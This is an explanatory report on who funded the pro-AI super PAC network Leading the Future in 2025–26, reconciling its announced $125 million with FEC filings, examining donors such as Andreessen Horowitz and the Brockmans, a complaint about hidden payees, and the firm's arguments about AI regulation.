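# Who funded Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC, in 2025

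## What Leading the Future is and what it has to disclose

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that spends money on congressional elections to shape the law on artificial intelligence. Investors and executives from the technology industry launched it in August 2025. It supports candidates of both parties who favour light federal regulation of AI and opposes those who want stricter rules. Its main committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that publishes US campaign finance reports. The network also includes a non-profit that can keep its donors private, so the public record of who funds Leading the Future is incomplete.

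### The disclosure rules

Super PACs date from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and trade unions could spend without limit on elections. A second lawsuit and several FEC decisions then led to the new kind of committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The second case began with a group named SpeechNow, which asked the FEC in November 2007 whether it had to register as a political committee and obey the cap on donations to such committees. The FEC had too few commissioners to issue an opinion, but its draft answered yes to both questions. SpeechNow and five individuals sued, and the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, ruled that a committee that makes only "independent expenditures" may take unlimited money from individuals. That July, the FEC allowed the Club for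 Growth, an advocacy group, to sponsor a committee of this type. The FEC also approved unlimited corporate donations, according to *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010), a newsletter by the law firm Wiley Rein.

The same newsletter lists the conditions on this freedom. The committee must register with the FEC and disclose everyone who gives it more than $200 in a calendar year. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them or their parties. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines an independent expenditure as spending that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, without the candidate's cooperation or request.

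A candidate's own campaign faces tighter limits on donations than a super PAC does. Federal law caps what one person may give it and bars companies from giving to it at all, though it too reports its donors to the FEC, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. Someone who wants to spend several million dollars supporting a candidate therefore cannot give the money to the campaign, but can give it to a super PAC, which buys the advertisements itself.

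The third type of organisation, the 501(c)(4), is named after a section of the US tax code. It is a non-profit that may do political work and generally does not have to name its donors publicly, but it does have to report some of its spending. According to the FEC, any group that is not a political committee must file a form with the agency once its independent expenditures on an election exceed $250 in a calendar year, and it may have to report within 48 or 24 hours, depending on the date and amount. After a lawsuit by a watchdog group, the FEC also changed some of the disclosure requirements for these filers, as it announced in its *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*. The change mainly affects people who give to influence a federal election. Someone who gives to the non-profit for its general work can still stay anonymous. An advertisement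 that promotes a policy without calling for anyone's election or defeat does not count as an independent expenditure.

People in American politics call this kind of spending "dark money". In that lawsuit, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*, the court cited a warning to Congress that gaps in the rules allow "dark money organizations to spend on politics without revealing their donors". Super PAC reports have a related weakness. They identify the direct donor, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that the direct donor is not necessarily the original source of the money. If a company or a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the report names that company or non-profit, and a reader may have no way of finding out where it got the money.

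A super PAC names its donors in periodic reports, so months can pass between a gift and its disclosure. Leading the Future received its first large gifts on 22 August 2025 and filed its year-end report, which runs to 31 December, on 30 January 2026. For those five months, the public could learn about its funding only from the group's own announcements. The delay was shorter in 2026, when reporters could read the committee's figures for the quarter ending in June by mid-July.

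### The committees and the people who run them

Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its lead committee, which collects most of the money and passes it to affiliates that buy the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared late in the 2026 campaign to back candidates who favour data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4).

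The figures below, for the 2025–26 election cycle, come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker that the writer Molly White builds from FEC data.

| Organisation | Role | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead committee | $75.1 million | – |
| Think Big | Democratic races | $5.5 million | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Republican races | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
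| Building the Future | Candidates who favour data centres | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | Non-profit, issue campaigns | Not public | – |

American Mission spent about 65 times what it raised, and Building the Future spent $2.5 million after raising nothing. Transfers covered the difference. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the lead committee sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up all the committees' receipts without removing transfers would count that money twice. The lead committee's donor list matters most for identifying who pays.

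Citation Needed argues that moving money through these layers "obscures the original source of the funds". This is only partly true of the super PACs. Think Big's name on an advertisement doesn't tell voters who funded the group, but a patient reader of FEC reports can trace a transfer back to the lead committee and then to its donors. Readers can't trace Build American AI's funding this way.

The non-profit launched in October 2025, two months after the super PAC. Its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, a person familiar with the plans told Axios (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The advertisements were to promote the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states, while the super PACs focused on candidates. The disclosure rules cover this kind of spending least.

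Two political consultants, one from each party, lead the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm with many Republican clients, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and then chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Their backgrounds suit a group that has to appeal to both parties. In Utah, Think Big ran an online advertisement that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, where the network supported the Republican Chris Gober, another advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) compares the two advertisements in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

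### One national framework, in two descriptions

The network's central demand is a single national framework for AI that would override differing state laws, which is known as federal preemption. Moffatt and Vlasto argue for it on grounds of economic growth, national security and competition with China. In their launch announcement, published in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By May 2026 it had added safety to its case. The group told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), a report on three of its Democratic endorsements, that the framework it wanted would create jobs, win the race against China and protect "the safety of kids, users and communities".

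An AI company usually sells the same product in every state, so one strict state can impose costs on its whole business. When the network began, California had already passed several AI laws and other states were considering their own. Earlier in 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, with support from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes this history alongside the launch. After the moratorium failed, an obvious next step was to elect a Congress more willing to override state laws.

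Critics describe the same aim as an attempt to weaken the law. Citation Needed says the network exists to "head off stricter AI regulation" through a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter election finance law, focuses more on the method in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It argues that a very small group of companies, executives and investors is buying influence over the rules for its own industry, and that the volume of money drowns out the views of ordinary voters.

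The two sides agree that the network wants one federal law but disagree about what it would contain. The phrase "national framework" could mean a law as demanding as the strictest state's, or one that cancels state laws and puts little in their place. Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws as such. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he points to its support for the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models.

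The history of that act is the best available test of his claim. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores helped lead the bill. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and cut the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the weaker version. It then spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one, CNBC reports. So the network accepts some regulation, even from a state, but the critics are right that it works against the stricter version when both are possible. According to the same report, the network differs less from Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, than the labels "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" suggest, since both want some guardrails and the head of Public First would accept preemption as part of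 a comprehensive federal law.

### The launch and the Fairshake model

The network announced its launch in the last week of August 2025 and named its first supporters: Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; Ron Conway, the investor who founded SV Angel; Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and now runs the investment firm 8VC; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. It expected other prominent firms and individuals to join within weeks. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and go national during 2026.

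It also said that it had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". A commitment is a promise, and a super PAC reports a contribution to the FEC only when the money arrives. Many accounts of the launch missed this distinction. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, wrote that the group "says it has amassed $100 million", which suggests that it already had the money. The announcement gave no figure for any single supporter, so in August 2025 nobody outside the group could tell who had promised how much. The group later said it had raised $125 million in 2025.

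Leading the Future took its plan from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC financed by crypto companies and investors, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC. As *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes, Fairshake first built up a very large fund, then spent heavily against candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked and gave generous support to friends and possible friends in either party. The size of such a fund influences politicians even before the group spends any of it, because a politician with no firm opinion on a technical subject has little to gain from annoying a group that can spend $10 million on one race. Because the group cares about a single issue, it can work with a conservative in one district and a liberal in the next.

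Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. A major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, later became law. Senate races and acts of Congress have many causes, so it is hard to say how much the money contributed, but people in the technology industry saw it as a success. Leading the Future closely copied Fairshake's arrangement, with the same mix of super PACs and non-profits and plans for similar scorecards to rate politicians. The two groups also share a strategist, Vlasto, who has been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to both.

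The network spent $37.6 million on 50 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to the latest count in Citation Needed's tracker. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the remaining 22% opposed Bores, who lost his primary. The network's largest general election spending was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race, as *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported two days after the vote.

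## How the $125 million compares with the filings

At the end of January 2026, the Leading the Future network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had started the new year with $70 million in cash, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Its three super PACs filed their year-end reports with the FEC on 30 January. The reports list the sources of $50.85 million and show combined cash of $49.6 million.

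The reports cover only the super PACs, and only money received by 31 December. The announcement also covered the non-profit and, judging by the arithmetic, money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

### Three reports and one pool of money

Each super PAC reports separately, so "the January filing" is three documents. Leading the Future, the lead committee, filed the most important one, its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 15 August to 31 December 2025. The committee took in $50,100,000 in contributions and earned $210,579 in bank interest. It paid out $11,039,408 and finished the year with $39,271,172.

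Most of the money Leading the Future paid out went to other groups in its network. It gave $500,000 to Build American AI in October and $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December. It spent $539,408 on its own running costs. About 70% of that went to Prusik Partners, a consultancy, and the rest paid for polling, compliance work and lawyers.

Think Big reported receipts of $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, each including $5 million from the December transfer. The three committees' receipts add up to $61.06 million, which counts the $10 million in transfers twice. The figures below exclude the transfers and interest. The two affiliates' totals come from a table of super PAC finances that the FEC (2026) generated in March.

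| Committee | Total receipts | Transfers in | Interest | Named outside contributions | Cash on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50,310,579 | $0 | $210,579 | $50,100,000 | $39,271,172 |
| Think Big | $5,500,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $5,381,648 |
| American Mission | $5,250,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $4,988,152 |
| All three | $61,060,579 | $10,000,000 | $210,579 | $50,850,000 | $49,640,972 |

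This also explains why news reports gave slightly different totals. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future had raised $50.3 million, which is the lead committee's receipts including interest. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gave $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliates, which matches the outside contributions to all three committees.

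The filings contradict NOTUS on one point, the amount given to the non-profit Build American AI. NOTUS wrote that the lead committee gave "$5 million each" to the two affiliated super PACs and Build American AI, which most readers would take to mean $15 million in all. The correct figure for the non-profit is $500,000, which Leading the Future reported as a single donation dated 9 October 2025. Three payments of $5 million would also come to more than the committee spent in the whole period.

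### The donors behind the $50.85 million

Six entries account for all the outside money.

| Donor | Receiving committee | Amount in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 | 49.2% |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 | 24.6% |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 | 24.6% |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises (Joe Lonsdale) | American Mission | $250,000 | 0.5% |
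| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | | $50,850,000 | 100% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

One venture capital firm and one married couple gave 98.3% of the money, split equally between them. All other donors gave a total of $850,000. The lead committee reported no contributions from small donors, meaning those who give too little to be listed by name. Conway and Lonsdale do not appear in its report because they gave directly to the affiliates.

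The lead committee listed Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million twice, first as a gift from A16Z Capital Management, the firm's legal entity, and then as $12.5 million each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It marked the founders' entries "partnership attribution", which means that they assign the firm's gift to named partners and do not add any money. NOTUS and Bloomberg Government both wrote that the two men gave $12.5 million each, which is fair as long as readers don't also count the firm's $25 million.

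Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity gave to the lead committee on 22 August 2025, a few days before the public launch. When the network announced more than $100 million in commitments in late August, the committee had received $25.1 million. The Brockmans gave on 12 September, bringing the total to $50.1 million, and the committee received no further contributions that year.

### Where the other $74 million could be

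The announced $125 million exceeds the named outside contributions by $74.15 million. The difference could include gifts to Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and unpaid commitments. NOTUS described the whole $125 million as money "raised", but the network had counted commitments in its launch figure and may have done so again.

The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year, and its super PACs reported $49.6 million. If the announcement was accurate, the non-profit side held the remaining $20.4 million. The lead committee had supplied only $500,000 of that, so other donors must have given the non-profit at least $19.9 million in 2025. The public record does not show who they were. They could be the same people and firms that gave to the super PACs, or companies that preferred not to be named.

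It is much less likely that the whole $74 million had arrived by then. The network said it had raised $55 million more than it had in cash, so if all of that money had come in, it must have spent $55 million by 31 December. Its super PACs paid a total of less than $1 million to recipients outside the network in 2025. The non-profit would have had to spend the other $54 million within a few months of its creation, whereas its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring.

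A large part of the $125 million was therefore probably still a promise at the end of the year. If the non-profit had spent nothing, donors still owed about $54 million. If it had already spent $10 million, they owed about $44 million. The network expected a second gift of $25 million from each of its two main sources, Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, and the $50 million that these would bring falls inside that range. The network has not published a breakdown, so this is an inference, but it gives a consistent set of accounts:

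| Part of the $125 million | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named outside contributions | $50.85 million | Year-end reports |
| Second gifts from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans | $50 million | Inference |
| Gifts to the non-profit from unnamed donors | About $24 million | Remainder |

On these figures, the non-profit received about $24.7 million in 2025, including the $500,000 from the lead committee. It spent a little over $4 million, which is believable given its advertising plans, and kept the remaining $20.4 million.

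The estimate is rough because the network rounded both of its figures, and an error of one or two million dollars in either would change the remainder. Other donors might also have promised money that they later gave to the non-profit or never gave. The conclusion that tens of millions of dollars had not yet arrived is more certain than the claim about whose money it was, because it depends only on the cash figures and how much a new non-profit could plausibly have spent.

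The non-profit has to file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, stating how much it raised in total, as NOTUS explains. That should eventually provide a partial check on the estimate. A total of around $25 million for 2025 would support it, while a total closer to $75 million would mean that nearly all the missing money went to the non-profit.

Leading the Future looked much stronger at the start of the election year by its announced total than by its filings. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC it was modeled on, took in $132.8 million in 2025 and ended the year with $191 million in cash, according to the FEC. The $125 million that Leading the Future announced nearly matched Fairshake's receipts for the year, but the outside money its super PACs reported was only 38% of those receipts, and their cash was about a quarter of Fairshake's.

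### The donor list in 2026

Andreessen Horowitz gave its second $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to the donor list in Citation Needed's tracker. If the January announcement included this gift as a commitment, adding it to the $125 million would count it twice. The list does not include the Brockmans' second gift.

The February gift raised named outside contributions for the 2025–26 election cycle to $75.85 million. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, the two main sources, had contributed about equally before then. The gift raised Andreessen Horowitz's share from 49.2% to 65.9% and reduced the Brockmans' to 33.0%. Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity together now account for 1.1%.

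Think Big had received $25.03 million by 14 October 2026, according to its page in a campaign finance tracker run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. Leading the Future gave $24.5 million of that, and Conway was still the only outside donor listed.

The lead committee's cash balance is consistent with this. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer. It then sent $20 million to its affiliates and still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios. A large new gift during those three months would have left a higher balance, unless the committee spent it immediately. In late October the whole network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis of the election spending. With that much unspent just before the vote, the network had little need for new donors.

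The evidence is weaker for the last weeks of the campaign. The super PACs' post-election reports were due on 3 December. Citation Needed's tracker showed no new outside donor in early December, but its donor list has no stated cut-off date and may not include those reports yet.

Building the Future is the committee most likely to add to the total. It reported no receipts up to 30 September and then spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. Its post-election report should be the first to show where that money came from. It probably came from the lead committee, which provided nearly all the money for the network's other super PACs, but it could also have come from a new donor.

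All the named donors were among the supporters the network announced at its launch. More than a year later, none of the other firms and individuals it had expected to join had appeared on the super PACs' donor lists. They may have given to the non-profit instead.

In September 2026, the non-profit Build American AI said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, starting in three battleground states (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). Less than a quarter of this can have come through the lead committee. Koltai found that by the start of November the committee had paid out about $52 million since its creation, $40 million of it to Think Big and American Mission, which left at most about $12 million for Build American AI. The rest of the $50 million must have come from donors who gave to the non-profit directly, or it was still only a commitment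 in September.

### Totals that count the same money twice

Several published totals for the network are too high. Citation Needed's tracker, for example, gives a combined total of $80.8 million. It leaves out transfers to American Mission but still counts the $5 million that Think Big received from the lead committee in December 2025. Without that transfer, the total is $75.85 million.

Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC in May, contains a larger error. It opens by claiming that a handful of wealthy investors had spent over $125 million on the network. Its list of donors to the lead committee includes $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity, which adds up to $125.1 million. But the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz is the same money as the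 firm's $50 million, listed twice because of partnership attribution. The correct total for these donors is $75.1 million.

Koltai also wrote in November that FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The same double count would produce exactly that number.

By coincidence, this mistake produces the same total the network announced in January. That announcement covered 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz gave the super PACs only $25 million, and it included the non-profit's money. The FEC reports have not confirmed the announced total, though someone reading the later accounts could easily conclude that they had. Even with the February gift, the named outside contributions are about $49 million short of it.

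### A complaint about hidden payees

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint alleges that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission hid the businesses they paid. It does not accuse them of hiding donors, so a ruling against them would add suppliers to the public record but leave the donor list unchanged.

By the end of April 2026, Think Big had spent $6.7 million, 96.8% of it on one company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had spent $4.4 million, 94.4% of it on another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company, and no other clients except a Florida committee that Leading the Future funds and that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor.

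The two super PACs reported paying these companies for an unusually wide range of work. Think Big's payments to Lantern covered research, polling, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, which separate specialist firms normally do. The complaint argues that the companies passed the money on to such firms, so the public cannot see those firms' names.

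Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but the committee does not always have to name its suppliers' subcontractors. The FEC set out this exception in 1983, in an opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The agency relied on three facts about the campaign's media company: it was separate from the campaign, it had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and it expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all three tests.

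It also cites cases in which the FEC acted against payments through intermediaries. In one, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted paying for a phone bank through his media company because he did not want the public to connect his campaign with a business linked to the white supremacist David Duke. A list of payees can reveal associations that a campaign would rather hide, and can help outsiders check whether a super PAC and a candidate are coordinating through a shared consultant.

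The evidence against the AI super PACs is strong in some respects but circumstantial. The matching registration dates, mail-centre addresses and lack of other clients are hard to explain if these companies are ordinary firms looking for business. But the Campaign Legal Center could not establish who runs them or whether they have employees, and it has no document showing that they only pass money on.

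The law is also less settled than the complaint's main argument suggests. In 2022, three FEC commissioners explained their votes to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC. In their view, a committee has to report payments to subcontractors only when the company it paid was merely a conduit. The Campaign Legal Center considers this reading wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. If future commissioners take the same view, the case could depend on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did any real work themselves.

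Leading the Future kept sending money through newly created Delaware companies after the complaint. By late October, the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Sledge's analysis. The group did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

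## Andreessen Horowitz: $25 million from a venture capital firm

Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm also known as a16z, gave $25 million on 22 August 2025 through its management company, A16Z Capital Management, LLC. The partnership attribution in the year-end report splits the gift equally between the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

### How one gift became three entries

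A limited liability company (LLC) can choose to be taxed in the US as a corporation or as a partnership. According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, that choice determines who counts as the donor when an LLC gives to a super PAC. If the LLC files as a corporation, the contribution is the company's own. If it files as a partnership, or has several owners and has made no choice, the contribution counts as coming from both the partnership and its partners.

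The partnership sends the money with a written notice that lists each contributing partner and their amount. The committee reports the full sum under the partnership's name, then adds an entry for each partner. The gift reduces those partners' profits.

Partners can divide a gift in two ways. If they all contribute, they can split it in proportion to their shares of the profits. In the FEC's example, a $1,000 gift from four partners who take 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the profits counts as $300, $200, $250 and $250. They can also agree on a different split or assign the gift to only some of the partners, but then only those partners' profits fall, by the amounts assigned to them. Andreessen and Horowitz are the management company's principal owners, and the report lists no other partner. Under either method, the whole $25 million came out of the two founders' share of the profits.

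These rules help to enforce the limits on gifts to candidates, since without them a wealthy person could give repeatedly through different partnerships. Super PACs have no such limits, and for some years the FEC's commissioners split 3–3 over gifts to them from LLCs. *Donors and Super PACs Beware*, from the law firm Nossaman, explains that a majority then applied the attribution rules to super PACs in a case about two gifts of $100,000. For super PACs, the rules are meant to show who is giving, because voters may learn nothing about an LLC's owners from its name. The committee and its treasurer are responsible for attributing gifts correctly, according to the Elias Law Group, another law firm.

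The founders' entries in the filing add no money. Leading the Future listed them on the same page as Perplexity's $100,000 gift, and that page's subtotal is $100,000.

Bloomberg Government's wording, that the two men "each gave $12.5 million", is therefore right about who bore the cost but less exact about who gave. It suggests that they gave from their private fortunes, as the Brockmans did, but the payment came from a business with a commercial interest in AI law.

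The $25 million came from the firm itself, the company that earns fees for managing the funds, and not from the money its clients invested in them.

### How the firm makes money

A venture capital firm pools money from outside investors into funds that buy shares in young private companies. Most of these companies fail or grow only a little, so the returns depend on a few very large successes. Andreessen Horowitz was founded in 2009 and now manages $106 billion, according to the data provider FINTRX's *Andreessen Horowitz*, up from $56 billion at the end of 2023. It charges its funds a percentage of their assets and takes a share of the profits as a performance fee.

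In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised more than $15 billion in new funds. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, put this at over 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. At a 2% annual management fee, which is common in the industry, the new funds alone would bring in $300 million a year. The firm's two gifts to Leading the Future, totaling $50 million, would equal about two months of those fees.

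The performance fee gives the firm a direct stake in the value of its companies. If the fee is 20% of profits, another common rate, the firm would recover the cost of the two gifts once they raised the funds' eventual profits by $250 million, or about 0.24% of the assets it manages. The founders presumably share these fees with colleagues, so their personal break-even point would be higher. Nobody can measure how much a super PAC changes the value of a portfolio, but a small effect would be enough for the gifts to make commercial sense.

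### The AI companies in its portfolio

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, whose president is the network's other main donor. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the investors that co-led the round with SoftBank (OpenAI, 2026).

The size of the firm's stake in OpenAI is not public, but the share it bought in that round was probably small. Venture investors supplied only about $10 billion of the total, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of five firms leading that part. The full $10 billion would have bought about 1.2% of OpenAI. The firm may hold more from earlier purchases.

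OpenAI is one of a16z's many AI holdings. *The Power Brokers*, a profile in the firm's own newsletter, counts a16z as an investor in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. Failory's *Andreessen Horowitz Unicorns*, a list of the firm's portfolio companies worth over $1 billion, also includes the model developers Mistral, valued at $14 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, at $12 billion.

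State laws would affect these companies in different ways.

| Business | Examples in the portfolio | State rules that could matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Developing large AI models | OpenAI, xAI, SSI, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab | Safety reports, transparency, liability for harm |
| Selling AI applications | Harvey (legal work), ElevenLabs (synthetic voices), companion chatbots | Consumer protection, child safety, impersonation, professional advice |
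| Self-driving cars | Waymo | Permits and road safety |
| Military technology | Anduril, Shield AI | Few, since the main customers are governments |

Compliance costs matter little to the biggest of them. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month in March 2026, so a law that cost it $10 million a year would take about 0.04% of its revenue. Even the paperwork could be a serious burden for a company with a dozen employees, and such a law could help OpenAI if it kept smaller rivals out of the market. A law that delayed a new model, banned a profitable product or made developers liable for what users do with their models could cost OpenAI far more.

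### The firm's argument for "Little Tech"

The firm presents its politics as a defence of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) use "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups, as opposed to Big Tech. They argue that large companies use their influence to get complicated regulations that new competitors can't afford to follow, which is known as regulatory capture. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promise to support politicians who help Little Tech and oppose those who don't, whatever their party or other views, and Leading the Future applies the same test to candidates.

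The firm wants the law to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development largely alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares this to murder law, which punishes a person who kills with a hammer but doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. On this view, governments should give prosecutors the training and staff to enforce existing laws rather than regulate how engineers build models, which adds costs without directly protecting anyone.

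The argument about state laws follows from this. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign some to each new state law, but a start-up may have none and has to take engineers off its product to comply. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) concludes that Congress should set the rules for designing and building models, while states enforce their existing laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights. It also discusses a temporary moratorium on state regulation, which would give researchers time to collect evidence on its costs and benefits.

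Late in 2025 the firm turned these ideas into a nine-part plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The plan would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent and give parents of older children more control. A federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks. The plan also proposes a public institute to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power and data. The firm argues that, because its funds last 10 to 20 years, it would lose out if a boom in unsafe products ended in a crash.

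Parts of this case are convincing. Fixed legal costs weigh more on a small company than on a large one. The proposals for shared computing power and for exempting less powerful models would do little for OpenAI, so the firm would have no reason to include them if Little Tech were only a slogan to protect its biggest investments.

But the argument fits the firm's portfolio badly. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users when the firm co-led its funding round, and it was valued higher than nearly every publicly traded company. Andreessen and Horowitz warn that successful start-ups become incumbents and then try to lock in their gains. By that account, some of the companies they fund may already be incumbents. The president of OpenAI, an odd ally for a campaign against powerful incumbents, was Leading the Future's other main backer in 2025.

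The argument also doesn't fit some of the disputed laws well. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* describes California's 2025 law as requiring transparency and safety reports from developers of "highly advanced AI models". New York's RAISE Act also covers advanced models. Most AI start-ups build on another company's model, so they wouldn't have to write such reports. They are more likely to be subject to state rules about how people use AI, and the firm's plan leaves most of those rules to the states. Even if Congress passed everything the firm asks for, a small company selling a hiring tool across the country could still face 50 sets of civil rights and consumer protection laws.

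The firm could reply that rules for large models also affect smaller companies indirectly. A start-up that adapts a freely available model depends on someone releasing it, and strict liability might discourage that. Some younger developers, such as Thinking Machines Lab, also train large models themselves. This is a reasonable point, but it defends a smaller and much richer group than start-ups without a lawyer.

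There is little evidence on how large the costs of state laws are. When somebody challenges a state law for burdening trade between states, a court has to weigh that burden against the law's local benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, an essay for the firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". The same lack of data weakens the firm's claim that a patchwork of state laws could cripple start-ups. The claim is plausible, but the firm's policy essays support it mainly with reasoning and examples.

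### The critics' case

Critics think the firm is simply paying for lighter rules on the companies it owns. Johnston (2026) makes the most detailed case in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, an investigation for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It examines 18 of the firm's investments, including gambling platforms, a site that hosts models for making fake images of real people, and AI companion apps that Johnston links to suicide. Johnston argues that many of these companies broke rules or exploited gaps in consumer protection, and that the weak regulation the firm favours would increase its profits. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

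One example is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the firm's start-up programme in October 2025. It runs thousands of social media accounts from racks of real phones and uses AI to make the accounts behave like people, so its clients' advertisements look like ordinary posts. Its founder said on a podcast that some supplement advertising of the kind he had worked on should probably be illegal.

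Doublespeed is a useful test of the firm's "punish harmful uses" principle. Fake accounts break the platforms' policies, but Johnston accepts that tactics like these may not explicitly break the law, so stopping Doublespeed could require a new law. The firm's federal plan allows for new laws where existing ones leave gaps, but the firm wants them to be narrow and based on evidence of harm.

Johnston chose what he considered the firm's most notorious investments, so his survey can't show what the whole portfolio is like. A $1 million investment is also far too small to explain a $25 million gift. The firm's holdings in OpenAI and the other large developers, which involve no scandal, provide a much stronger financial motive.

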